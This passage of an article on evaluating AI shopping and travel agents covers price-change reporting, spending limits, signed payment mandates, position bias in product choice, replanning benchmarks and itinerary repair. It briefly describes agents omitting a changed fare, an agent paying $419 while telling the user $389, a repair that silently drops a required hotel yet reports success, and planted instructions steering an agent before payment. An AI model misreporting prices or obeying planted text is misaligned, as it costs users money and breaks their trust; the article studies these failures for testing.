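Fisher reports only one session for each model in each test, 21 in all, plus the five local ones. If models mentioned a new price half the time, there would be no mention of it in four sessions in a row one time in sixteen.

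Another problem is that the prices were random, so each model faced a different change. Two of the three changes that models reported were price falls, which leaves only one example of an agent reporting a rise. Fisher does not give the old and new prices for the sessions without the instruction, so it is unclear how much more or less those users paid. A better experiment would set the new price in advance, so that every model faces the same rise, and run each scenario many times.

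The models also date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since released several stronger ones. Fisher has a commercial interest in problems of this kind, because Fisher's business is checking how well agents and sellers work together. The article includes the prompts, settings and recordings, so anyone can repeat the tests, but nobody seems to have published an independent repetition or a rerun with newer models. In *UCP Playground at 1,000+ Agent Sessions*, Fisher acknowledges that the Playground's early shopping data were thin and that the main success rates changed with every new run. The travel results could easily change with more runs too.

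A larger academic study provides independent evidence on the related question of whether models recheck information when they should. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations for *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, on subjects that change at different speeds, from published regulations to hotel bookings and stock prices. Each conversation had three versions, with a shorter or longer gap before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judgement was clear.

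They then averaged two rates for each model: how often it called a tool when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. Guessing scores 50%, and none of the 18 models scored above 65%, even when every message carried a time stamp. The time stamps made most models call tools more often, including when people saw no need. Models also called tools more as conversations grew longer, perhaps treating the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed.

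Most of these models are older than Fisher's, and the study did not test whether they report a changed price. But the study lends support to Fisher's claim that models can explain what an expiry time means and still fail to use it.

### A $389 fare that becomes $419

Fisher's article gives the example of a seat that costs $389 now and might cost $419 in ten minutes. Suppose a user sees the $389 fare and tells the agent to book it, but the offer expires and a new search shows the same seat at $419. No other flight is suitable, so the agent does not have to choose between flights again. The right action depends on what the user allowed.

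| What the user said | What the agent should do at $419 | What would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Spend at most $400" | Report the new fare and ask | Buying, which exceeds the limit by $19 |
| "Spend at most $450" | Buy, then report that the fare rose to $419 | Asking first, since the limit already covers the new fare |
| "Book the $389 flight", with no limit | Report the new fare and ask | Buying at a price the user never approved |
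| "Buy it without asking me" | Buy, then report that the fare rose to $419 | Asking first |

In every case, the agent must state the new price in its message. If an agent with a $450 limit buys a flight at $419 and reports only that the flight is booked, it has stayed within its authority but failed to report the new price.

The two cases without a limit are debatable. Few people who had approved $389 would want to be asked about $390, and an agent with permission to buy without asking should still stop if the fare has risen to $1,900. The scenario's writer can avoid the dispute by stating a tolerance in the request. With a tolerance of 5% on $389, for example, the agent may pay up to $408.45 and must ask about $419.

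A user can also combine instructions, such as "at most $400, and don't ask me". If the fare rises to $419, the agent may neither buy the ticket nor wait for an answer. It should end the task and report that the fare is now $19 over the limit, which counts as a correct refusal.

These distinctions also matter for Fisher's results. The users in the 35-second test had set no price limit and had told the agent to book the cheapest options it had found. It is debatable whether that instruction covered a higher price, but leaving the new price out of the final message was a failure either way.

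### Counting both kinds of mistake

A test that counts only unauthorised purchases gives a perfect score to an agent that asks before buying anything. Such an agent is of little use, because the user could book the flight themselves with about as much effort. Counting only completed bookings rewards an agent that always buys.

Including both kinds of scenario is not enough if one kind is much more common. Suppose that the agent is free to buy in 90 scenarios and has to stop in 10. An agent that always buys then passes 90% of them. The measure that Cheng and colleagues used for tool calls solves this problem, and it is easy to adapt:

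Score = ½ × (share of runs where the agent stopped when it had to + share of runs where it bought when it was free to)

An agent that always buys now scores 50%, and so does one that always asks, whatever the mix of scenarios.

Developers should still look at the two shares separately. Suppose two agents each have 20 runs in which they must stop and 20 in which they may buy. The first makes 2 unauthorised purchases and interrupts needlessly 8 times, so its score is ½ × (90% + 60%) = 75%. The second makes 8 unauthorised purchases and interrupts needlessly twice, so it also scores 75%. Most users would prefer the first agent, especially if the tickets were non-refundable.

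Needless questions annoy the user and delay the purchase. While the agent waits for an answer, the $419 fare can expire too, and the user may approve a price that is no longer available. A scenario can test this by making the simulated user answer after 20 minutes. A good agent would place a hold before asking, if the seller offers one that lasts long enough, and would check the price again after the answer.

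Users who get too many questions may also stop reading them. In *Paying to Know*, a position paper on shopping agents, Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026) warn that assistants tend to interrupt too early and that fixed rules about when to interrupt can cause alarm fatigue. They argue that an agent should weigh the value of an answer against the disruption to each user. This is sensible but hard to test, because the right decision then varies by user. A test that states the user's price limit or tolerance for price changes has a clear correct answer.

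### Instructions to the agent

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to report price changes. A developer can write this into the agent's standing instructions so users do not have to remember it. A one-sentence instruction was enough for three of the four models in Fisher's test.

The wording of the instructions probably matters. Cheng and colleagues first gave models a general reminder that the environment might change and that they should be aware of elapsed time, but it had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but hardly helped most other models. Training small open-weight models on examples of the right decision produced large gains.

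An agent can still ignore an instruction, as Gemini did in Fisher's test. Developers therefore need to measure how often this happens, both when prices rise and when they fall, before relying on the instruction to protect users' money.

### A required acknowledgement

Fisher proposes that a seller's system either include the previous price in new search results or refuse a booking until the agent acknowledges the change. In the example, the agent would have to send back a field confirming the new fare of $419.

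This makes the change hard for the agent to miss, but the agent can fill in the field without telling the user. The seller's system also has to recognise that the new offer replaces the old one, which it cannot do if the agent saw the $389 fare on another site.

UCP already has some of the necessary features. A seller can attach a warning to a checkout, and the software acting for the buyer must show it to the buyer. A seller can also require the buyer to review the order personally. UCP also forbids changing quantities silently. If an agent orders fasteners by the pound from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram, the supplier must reject the order or convert it with a visible warning. But the August 2026 version of UCP's checkout rules has no standard error code for a changed price, so sellers who want to flag a price change must choose their own code and wording.

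### Limits enforced by the payment system

A $400 spending cap blocks the $419 payment, and it also covers any taxes the agent overlooked. But it still allows price increases that keep the total under $400, and it only works if the user has set a limit.

Testers should run such scenarios with the cap to check whether the user's money is safe and whether the agent reacts sensibly to a refused payment. They should also run them without the cap to measure how often the agent would have overspent, which matters if some users never set a cap.

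### Signed purchase authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches a signed permission, called a *mandate*, to each purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to use a mandate.

If the user is present, the seller signs the final checkout, and a trusted screen shows it to the user for approval. Ordinary program code, not a language model, has to run this screen. The approval contains a digital fingerprint of that checkout, so permission to pay $389 cannot be used for a checkout at $419, and the agent has to return to the user with the new price.

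A user who will be absent at the time of purchase signs a set of limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The limits can cover the items, the sellers, the amount of a payment and the total budget. When the agent later finds a suitable offer, the seller checks the order against the limits on items and sellers, and the payment side checks the amount. The $419 fare fails this check if the limit is $400 and passes if it is $450. The seller or the payment provider can also send an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly. AP2 recommends that permissions given in advance expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces the risk that an agent uses an old one after the user's plans change.

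In the $400 and $450 cases, this gives the same protection as a cap and adds a record that all sides can check. It also handles the case without a limit, as long as the user is there to approve the final price.

Under UCP, signed mandates apply only where both the seller and the agent's platform support them. Elsewhere, the agent must send the user to a trusted screen to place the order, which is safe but prevents the agent from buying while the user is away. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites a finding by Lan and colleagues that AP2 software can be vulnerable to the reuse of old mandates unless each mandate is tied to the circumstances in which the user gave it.

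The limits themselves may be wrong. The agent drafts the mandate from its conversation with the user, and AP2 does not specify how. If the user says "around $400" and the agent writes $450, the mistake becomes binding once the user signs, unless they notice it on the screen first. An attacker can exploit the same step. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) cites security tests by Debi and colleagues in which planted instructions influenced an agent's reasoning before anyone signed. In either case, the payment system can work correctly and still complete a bad purchase.

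The same paper points out that AP2 also does not specify what the user must learn about an important change before approving it. The trusted screen has to show $419, but a user who has forgotten the earlier fare may not realise that it went up. If the user later objects, the signed records show what each side agreed to, but AP2 does not define who should reimburse whom or how to settle the dispute, according to *Quantifying Trust* (2026).

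A mandate controls only the purchase, so a developer still has to test the agent's messages separately. For example, an agent with a valid mandate for up to $450 can pay $419 for a flight and then tell the user it cost $389.

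## Choosing again when prices move

An agent that notices a new price still has to decide whether its earlier choice is the best one. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheaper of two equally good hotels, the Mill at $100 and the Quay at $110. The agent chooses the Mill, but before it books, the Mill's price rises to $130. The agent should now book the Quay. If the Mill's price had risen only to $105, the agent should have kept it. A test needs both cases, or an agent that switches after every change would pass.

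An agent that books the Mill at $130 may have missed that the Quay is now cheaper, or it may have carried on with a plan it made at the old prices. It may also have seen both prices and still preferred the Mill because it came first on the page or had a flattering label. The final booking is the same in every case, but a developer can narrow down the cause with extra runs:

1. Start the agent afresh, with the Mill at $130 from the beginning. If it now books the Quay, the outdated plan probably caused the original failure.
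2. If it still books the Mill, swap the two hotels' places and labels on the page. If the agent switches to the Quay, position or labels had outweighed the price. If it stays with the Mill, it probably missed the difference, or it likes something else about the Mill, such as the name.

### One cheaper item among eight

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, used a simulated shop called ACES to test how agents choose products. The agent looks at a screenshot of a page showing eight products in two rows of four, then puts one in the cart. There are no other pages to read, so bad navigation can't cause a failure. The tests cover eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

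In the simplest price tests, the eight listings are identical except that one is cheaper. The instructions ask for a good product for a typical person and don't mention price, but the agent should still choose the cheapest listing. The table shows how often each model failed to do so. The last two columns come from tests in which every listing had its own random price, with a standard deviation of either $0.30 or 20% of the category's average price.

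| Model | One item 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Random prices, small spread | Random prices, large spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
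| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 3.5's failure rate was close to chance when the discount was 1%. Two versions later, the failure rate was near zero. All these models are now old, and a current model should pass the easy versions of this test.

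Random prices reduced errors for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did worse with a small random spread than with a single 1% discount, so Allouah and colleagues' statement that random prices reduce errors does not hold for every model. A likely reason is that one different price stands out among seven equal ones, whereas eight slightly different prices have to be compared one by one. Flight search results look more like the random spread. Some of these failures cost the buyer almost nothing, such as paying 30 cents more for a washing machine.

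The models' explanations show that some failed because they treated all eight listings as identical. Others identified the cheapest one but chose the "standard" price, or dismissed the low price as a display error or a temporary discount. A test of falling prices should therefore check whether the agent believes that a genuine price cut is real.

The agents were better at obeying a stated limit. When Allouah and colleagues set a budget that only one product fit, six of the seven models always chose it, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to do so 4% of the time.

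### How strongly price affects the choice

Most products differ in more than price, so there is often no single correct choice. For these cases, Allouah and colleagues measured how much each feature affected what the agent bought. They ran 500 trials in each category, with eight real products on the page. In every trial they shuffled the positions and randomly changed the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly labelled some products "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining". Because these changes were random, a feature that consistently went with more purchases must have caused the increase.

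They then fitted a *conditional logit*, a standard statistical model of choices among several options. It gives each product a score:

U_ij = β_pos · x_ij + Σ_t β_t d_ijt + β_price ln(p_ij) + β_rating r_ij + β_rev ln(n_ij) + θ_j + ε_ij

The probability that the agent chooses product j in trial i is then:

P_ij = exp(V_ij) / Σ_k exp(V_ik)

- i is the trial, j is a product, and k runs over all eight products on the page.
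- U_ij is how attractive product j is to the agent in trial i, and V_ij is the same score without its random part, ε_ij.
- x_ij records the product's position (whether it is in the top row, and whether it is in column 1, 2 or 3). β_pos contains the weight of each position compared with the bottom row and column 4.
- d_ijt is 1 if the product has label t and 0 if it does not, and β_t is that label's weight.
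- p_ij is the price, r_ij the rating and n_ij the number of reviews. β_price, β_rating and β_rev are their weights, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- θ_j is the product's constant appeal, such as its brand or picture.
- ε_ij covers everything else that varies. It follows a distribution called Type I extreme value, which is what makes the formula for P_ij so simple.

For Claude Sonnet 4, β_price was −1.623. The *odds* of buying a product are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of choosing something else. If one product's price rises by 10% and nothing else changes, its odds are multiplied by 1.10^−1.623 ≈ 0.857, a fall of about 14%. A product that the agent chose 10% of the time has odds of 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.111. After the price rise, its odds are about 0.095, a probability of 8.7%.

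The same coefficients can express the value of other features as prices. For each feature, the last three rows of the table show how much a seller could raise the price without losing sales if the product gained that feature.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| β_price | −1.623 | −1.612 | −2.190 |
| Change in odds after a 10% price rise | −14.3% | −14.2% | −18.8% |
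| Move from bottom row to top row | +112.6% | +91.2% | +17.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |

All three models preferred lower prices, and Allouah and colleagues note that this preference is broadly as strong as estimates for human shoppers. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product to the top row mattered about as much as halving its price.

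### When position and labels outweigh price

The models also favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. These preferences can change when a developer updates the model.

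Allouah and colleagues found that position still affected the models' choices when they replaced the screenshots with a plain text list of products, much like what a travel agent gets from a flight-search tool. With Claude Sonnet 4, the odds of a product being chosen were 7.5 times as high in first place on the list as in last. With GPT-4.1 they were 2.9 times as high, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash they were highest in third place.

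Telling the agents to ignore position helped only a little. In the screenshot version, the top row had been worth a price difference of 105% to Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% to GPT-4.1 in a second round of trials. With the instruction, it was still worth 80% and 75%. What helped much more was to add that the user was price-sensitive. The top row was then worth only 11% and 7%, and the "Overall Pick" label had almost no effect on either model. (These percentages follow from the published coefficients by the same method as the table.)

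A large position effect may partly reflect a vague request, because an agent that hasn't been told the user's priorities can easily default to the top of the page. Even so, 11% of a $400 fare is $44, which most travellers would want to save. Developers should test both vague requests and requests for a low price, since real users will make both.

Sellers can also exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category, using only its real features, and repeated the test. In three quarters of the cases, the new title made no significant difference. But one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points, even though its price and competitors stayed the same.

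Position can also spoil a test of price shocks. Many travel sites sort by price, so a flight whose fare rises also moves down the list. If the agent then chooses another flight, it may have reacted to the price, the position or both. To isolate the effect of price, a tester can keep the order the same in the base and disrupted runs. A second set of runs with normal sorting shows what users would get.

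Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of the ACES tests and switched off reasoning where it was optional, because they expected shopping agents to need quick answers. An agent that reasons before buying may compare prices more carefully, so the ACES results may not apply to it.

### Why a 10% rise says little about a doubling

For a larger price rise, the same formula gives a prediction based on mostly smaller changes, which a developer should not treat as a test result. For Claude Sonnet 4, it predicts that doubling a product's price would multiply the odds of purchase by 2^−1.623 ≈ 0.32, so a 10% chance of purchase would drop to about 3.5%.

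In the ACES trials, about two thirds of the prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original, and only about one in a hundred was more than double. The formula assumes that every 10% rise has the same effect on the odds, whatever the price was before. But an agent might accept a $100 hotel at $130 and reject it at $200, or decide that $200 must be an error. The few doubled prices in the data would barely affect the fitted coefficient, so the formula could miss this change in behavior. For the same reason, the finding that the top row is worth a 112.6% price rise is better read as evidence of a large effect than as an exact figure.

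The formula also can't show how a general price rise changes choices. If every price on the page doubles, every product's score falls by the same amount and the probabilities don't change. That is reasonable for toothpaste, but if a storm doubles every air fare to a city, a sensible traveller might take the train or stay at home. The agents in ACES had no such alternatives, because they had to buy one of the eight products.

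In each ACES trial, an agent saw one fixed set of prices and chose once, so the experiment compares separate agents that saw different prices. It does not show what an agent does when a $200 fare it has planned around rises to $400.

A developer who wants to test how an agent responds when a price doubles has to script that increase. One way is to raise a single fare by 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% in otherwise identical scenarios and record how often the agent switches at each step. With 50 runs per step, a switching rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a sudden jump in the rate.

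### CostBench and outdated plans

The best evidence on outdated plans comes from *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025), where costs change while the agent is working. The agent plans one part of a trip, such as the hotel or a restaurant. It has to identify the traveller's preferences, search, filter the results in several steps and make a final choice. Each step has its own tool, which costs 15 to 25 units to use. Combined tools carry out several steps in a row, for slightly more or less than the total cost of the separate tools. The agent has to finish the task with the cheapest sequence of tools.

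These costs are charges for using the tools, not fares or room rates, and the agent never buys a ticket. The nearest real equivalent would be a booking service that charges for each search. The results are therefore evidence about replanning when costs change, and only indirect evidence about shopping.

In an invented example, an agent must complete four steps that cost 20, 18, 22 and 16 units, or 76 in all. A combined tool does the first two for 37, and another does the last two for 39. The cheapest plan is to use the combined tool for the first two steps and separate tools for the rest, at 37 + 22 + 16 = 75. After the agent has done the first two steps, prices change, and the last two now cost 24 and 17 separately or 40 together. An agent that checks prices again switches to the combined tool and pays 40 instead of the 41 it would pay under its old plan.

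*CostBench* has four kinds of event, which occur partway through the task and always leave at least one way to finish it. Qian and colleagues measured how much each event changed the cheapest sequence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They also measured *exact matches*, the share of runs in which the agent called the same tools in the same order as the cheapest sequence.

| Event | What happens | Announced? | Change in cheapest sequence | Effect on exact matches |
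|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | The tool that the agent has just called fails | Yes | 0.538 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lose about 5 to 10 points |
| Changed preference | The user wants something different | Yes | 0.295 | Every model tested loses some |
| Changed cost | Every tool gets a new charge | No | 0.378 | GPT-5 loses about 20 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost 40 |
| Removed tools | Some combined tools disappear | No | 0.214 | No consistent effect |

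GPT-5 was the best of the ten models. When nothing changed during the task, it matched the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks but in just under 75% of eight-step tasks, the hardest ones. When costs changed, its score in the hardest setting fell to 34.9%. Repeated changes lowered scores further. In seven-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from about 45% to roughly 10% after three cost changes.

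Longer tasks are harder because agents have more sequences of tools to compare. A five-step task has 15 possible sequences, and an eight-step task has 127. The instructions told agents to list every sequence and add up its cost, and the models that listed more of them scored higher. Removing tools may have done little harm because it left fewer sequences to compare.

Banning a tool changed the cheapest sequence more than new costs did, but it hurt GPT-5 and Gemini less. Qian and colleagues suggest that unannounced changes are harder because the agent has to detect them before it can replan. However, the new costs appeared in the tool descriptions, and the agent had instructions to check for changes at every step.

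This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. When a tool fails, the agent loses one option and the other costs stay the same. When every charge changes, the agent has to notice the change and also redo all its sums. A tester could separate these two difficulties by running the same cost change with and without an announcement. If the announcement restores most of the lost score, the problem was noticing the change. If it doesn't, the developer could give the agent a small program that compares the sequences.

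The models tested in *CostBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Later models probably replan better, as Claude Opus 4.7 did on *Gaia2*'s Adaptability scenarios. But prices don't change in those scenarios, so a developer using a current model would still have to measure how well it replans when they do.

### Completing a task and completing it cheaply

An agent can complete a task but waste money doing it, so *CostBench* scores completion and cost separately. The models rank quite differently on the two scores. An agent completes a task if it returns the right final answer, regardless of how much it spends. The table covers five-step tasks without events.

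| Model | Task completed | Exact match | Average overspending (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 0.060 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 0.312 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 0.108 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | 1.179 |

These five models look about equally good on completion alone. GPT-5 has more exact matches than completed tasks because an agent can follow the cheapest sequence and still misread what the traveller wants. Exact matches also exclude runs that never reached the end.

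The last column shows that exact matches are a poor measure of waste. Qwen3-32B rarely found the cheapest sequence, but it overspent by an average of only 0.108 units on a task that costs about 100. Gemini found the cheapest sequence far more often but still overspent more, because it made unnecessary calls in a few runs.

The overspending is so small because of how *CostBench* sets its charges. Every complete sequence covers the same steps and so has the same basic charges. One sequence is cheaper than another only because of small random differences in the charges for combined tools, which were usually a fraction of a unit in the main experiment. GPT-5's fall to 34.9% is good evidence that it often failed to find the new best plan, but it does not mean that following the wrong plan was expensive. When Qian and colleagues made the differences larger, the models chose better, just as the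 agents in ACES found a 10% discount more easily than a 1% one.

For fares, the natural measure is how much the agent overspends. Suppose the cheapest acceptable trip costs $400. One agent always books a $402 trip. Another books the $400 trip nine times out of ten and a $900 trip once. The first agent never books the cheapest trip and the second does 90% of the time, but the first overspends by an average of $2 per trip and the second by $50. A developer should report how often the agent completes the task, its average overspending and its worst cases.

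### Cheaper, but still the right product

A low price only helps if the product is what the user asked for. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop using Taobao listings, with about 120 similar products in each narrow category. The agents often got the category and price right but missed details such as the size or colour. GPT-5 had the best overall result, but it bought a product that met every requirement in only 32.65% of tasks. The paper's main comparison includes models from 2025.

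Wang and colleagues show how much an agent's result depends on the scoring method. Suppose a user specifies four attributes, two options and a price limit. The agent finds a product in the right category and within the limit, with three of the attributes and one of the options. Their lenient score is the share of all requirements met, (3 + 1 + 1) / 7 ≈ 71%. Their strict score multiplies the shares met for attributes, options and price, which gives 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 37.5%. The full-success score is zero because some requirements are unmet. If the same product were over the price limit, the strict score would also be zero, but the lenient score would still be 57%. A test of price shocks should not use a score that gives so much credit to a purchase over the limit.

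When a user buys several items, a price cut on one can raise the total. Suppose a basket costs $102 and a coupon takes $20 off orders of at least $100, so the user pays $82. If one item becomes $6 cheaper, the basket costs $96, the coupon no longer applies, and the user pays $14 more than before. The agent should look for another coupon or a useful item to add or swap in, which it can do only if it recalculates the whole basket.

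*ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests agents on filling baskets with coupons and a budget. Each task starts from a hidden basket that meets all the requirements, which guarantees that a solution exists. Language models judge parts of the agent's basket, with 97.00% to 97.57% agreement with expert-reviewed human verdicts, and ordinary programs check the rest. The hidden basket need not be the cheapest solution, so to measure overspending, a tester would also have to search for the cheapest acceptable basket and repeat the search after every scripted price change.

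## Rebooking after cancellations and storms

A cancelled flight can make a traveller miss other bookings. Suppose a traveller has eight bookings for a long weekend: a flight that lands at noon on Friday, an airport transfer, a hotel for three nights, a museum tour on Friday at 15:00, dinner that evening, a concert on Saturday, a boat trip on Sunday and a flight home on Monday. The airline then cancels the Friday flight. If the replacement lands at 21:00, the traveller misses the transfer, the tour and the dinner. If it lands on Sunday morning, the traveller also misses the concert and two of the hotel nights.

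How much of a trip can be kept after a cancellation depends partly on the replacement flight. An agent that books the cheapest new flight before checking the other bookings can disrupt more of the trip than the cancellation did. *WorldTravel*, which tests trip planning on pages that resemble real travel sites, focuses on how bookings depend on each other. One ticket or reservation can affect everything after it, and one missed time slot can make the whole plan impossible.

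A valid repair meets the user's original requirements and uses only services that are still available. It should also keep the bookings that still work. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, the September 2026 comparison of repair methods, treats keeping bookings as a preference rather than a condition, so an itinerary that breaks a requirement gets no credit for resembling the old one. The requirements stay fixed. A method that silently drops a concert the user asked for has failed, even if the rest of the itinerary fits together.

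*Preservation* measures how much of the old plan survives:

Preservation = unchanged parts of the original plan / all parts of the original plan

The study counts each of these as one part: the flight on each route, the hotel or hire car in each city, the city for each day, and each day's set of attractions.

### Three ways to repair a trip

Full replanning ignores the old itinerary. A language model reads the request and lists the requirements, such as the dates, the budget and any hotel the user insists on, in a fixed format. An ordinary program combines these with the flights, hotels and attractions that remain and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The program checks up to 25 combinations and turns a solution into a new itinerary.

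Hierarchical repair starts from the old itinerary and uses no language model. A program called IPyHOPPER arranges the trip as a tree of tasks, where a large task, such as a stay in Lindholm, might branch into smaller ones, such as reserving a hotel. It runs through the plan in the changed environment until a step fails, then replaces the smallest part of the tree that contains the failure. If the hotel has closed, it tries another, and if none fits, it moves up the tree and replans a larger part. It stops searching after 300 seconds.

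In local editing, a language model selects what to change in the itinerary. It receives the request, the old itinerary, the disruption and the updated data, and may add, replace or delete items. All other items stay in the plan. The model gets two rounds to fix one disruption, and one more for each additional disruption.

The editing method is adapted from *iTIMO* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *iTIMO* took real sightseeing routes in Toronto, Melbourne and Florence, had a language model spoil each one by adding, removing or swapping a stop, and asked other models to restore the original. This task has little to do with cancellations, since the routes contain no times and nothing closes or sells out. Removing a misplaced stop was easier than putting back a missing one. On the Florence routes, OpenAI's o4-mini restored the original in 51% of cases that needed a removal and 26% of those that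 needed an addition. A model that added a different but equally good stop got no credit, so the scores probably understate how useful the edits were.

### One disruption at a time

The September study tested the three methods on 500 trips with a single disruption. In 375 of them, a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable and a valid repair existed. In the other 125, the unavailable item was a hotel that the user had insisted on, so the correct response was a refusal. The language models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. Preservation was measured only on successful repairs.

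| Method | Model | Repaired, of 375 | Correctly refused, of 125 | Overall success | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini | 96.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 65.4% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek | 90.1% | 68.0% | 84.6% | 65.3% |
| Full replanning | Qwen | 88.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 95.7% | 100% | 96.8% | 92.7% |
| Local editing | Gemini | 83.7% | 100% | 87.8% | 92.6% |
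| Local editing | DeepSeek | 84.8% | 100% | 88.6% | 92.3% |
| Local editing | Qwen | 73.3% | 48.0% | 67.0% | 92.0% |

Full replanning with Gemini beat hierarchical repair by one case in 500, which is no real difference, but it preserved much less of the plan. On the 346 trips that both methods repaired, hierarchical repair made one change on average and kept 92.7% of the plan, while full replanning made 6.8 changes and kept 64.7%.

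That gap does not show that a solver has to change so much of a trip, because this one had no instruction to keep any of the original plan. A developer could set the solver to choose the valid itinerary with the fewest changes, which might shrink the gap a great deal. The study did not test this.

The refusal results need similar caution. All 125 impossible cases have the same form, so a method could get every one right by refusing whenever the unavailable hotel is one the user required. The scores show whether a method recognised that conflict, but not whether it could establish that no plan exists when the conflict is less obvious, as when each leg of a journey has seats but every combination costs slightly too much.

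Even so, two of the seven configurations did badly. Full replanning with DeepSeek missed 40 of the 125 conflicts. Gemini missed none with the same solver, so the fault probably lies in the step where the model writes out the requirements. If the model leaves out the required hotel, the solver will find a consistent trip with a different hotel. A user told that the repair had succeeded might not notice the change until check-in.

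The mix of cases affects the overall score here, as it does in tests of price limits. With DeepSeek, full replanning repaired more of the solvable trips than local editing, 338 against 318, but scored lower overall because it failed to refuse so many of the impossible ones. If fewer than about one case in seven had been impossible, instead of one in four, full replanning would have scored higher.

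### Several disruptions at once

In each of the study's other 200 trips, two or three parts of the plan became unavailable at once, but a solution still existed. Fifty trips lost the flight and hotel, 50 the flight and an attraction, 50 the hotel and an attraction, and 50 all three. Computing costs are averages per trip. Model providers charge by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, processed.

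| Method | Model | Repaired | Repaired when all three failed | Preservation | Tokens | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini | 93.0% | 46 of 50 | 57.3% | 1,594 | 4.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 40 of 50 | 57.0% | 1,086 | 2.6 s | 4.9 s |
| Full replanning | Qwen | 84.0% | 40 of 50 | 57.1% | 1,173 | 4.1 s | 6.3 s |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 89.0% | 41 of 50 | 86.7% | 0 | 2.3 s | 20.2 s |
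| Local editing | Gemini | 67.0% | 19 of 50 | 86.2% | 67,631 | 30.8 s | 31.6 s |
| Local editing | DeepSeek | 75.5% | 32 of 50 | 86.7% | 34,843 | 12.3 s | 13.2 s |
| Local editing | Qwen | 67.0% | 24 of 50 | 86.4% | 39,182 | 16.8 s | 19.3 s |

Local editing had the most trouble. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of the 50 trips that lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of the 50 that also lost an attraction. The extra closure may not fully explain the drop, because the groups use different itineraries that were not matched for difficulty.

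Editing also used by far the most tokens of any method. On single disruptions, it used 19,000 to 25,000 tokens to make about one change, while full replanning used at most 1,400 to make six or seven. The editing model has to read the itinerary and the available alternatives, whereas the replanning model only has to extract the requirements.

Hierarchical repair usually finished in about two seconds, but it hit the 300-second limit on 12 of the 200 trips. Those 12 account for nearly all the difference between its median and mean times. Five minutes is a long wait when seats are selling out, so a developer could stop the search after about ten seconds and switch to full replanning.

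A shopping or travel agent could use such a program as a tool. The agent would still have to read the request correctly, make and cancel the bookings, and explain the result. The September study tested only how well the request was read. All three methods only produce a revised itinerary and don't carry it out, so problems such as losing money on a non-refundable room or a refund failing to arrive never come up.

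### When the larger change is better

For the weekend in Lindholm, suppose that two valid repairs exist and both fit the budget.

| | Early flight | Direct flight |
|---|---|---|
| New flight | Leaves at 05:10, two connections, lands at 11:50 | Leaves at 11:00, lands at 13:30 at a more distant airport |
| Other changes | None | New transfer; museum tour moves to Saturday morning, free of charge |
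| Bookings changed | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Preservation | 7/8 = 87.5% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| Extra cost | $240 | $20 |

The early flight preserves more of the original plan, but most people would take the direct flight, which saves $220 and lets them sleep. They would choose the early flight if the tour were sold out on Saturday, or if they were going to Lindholm mainly to see the museum.

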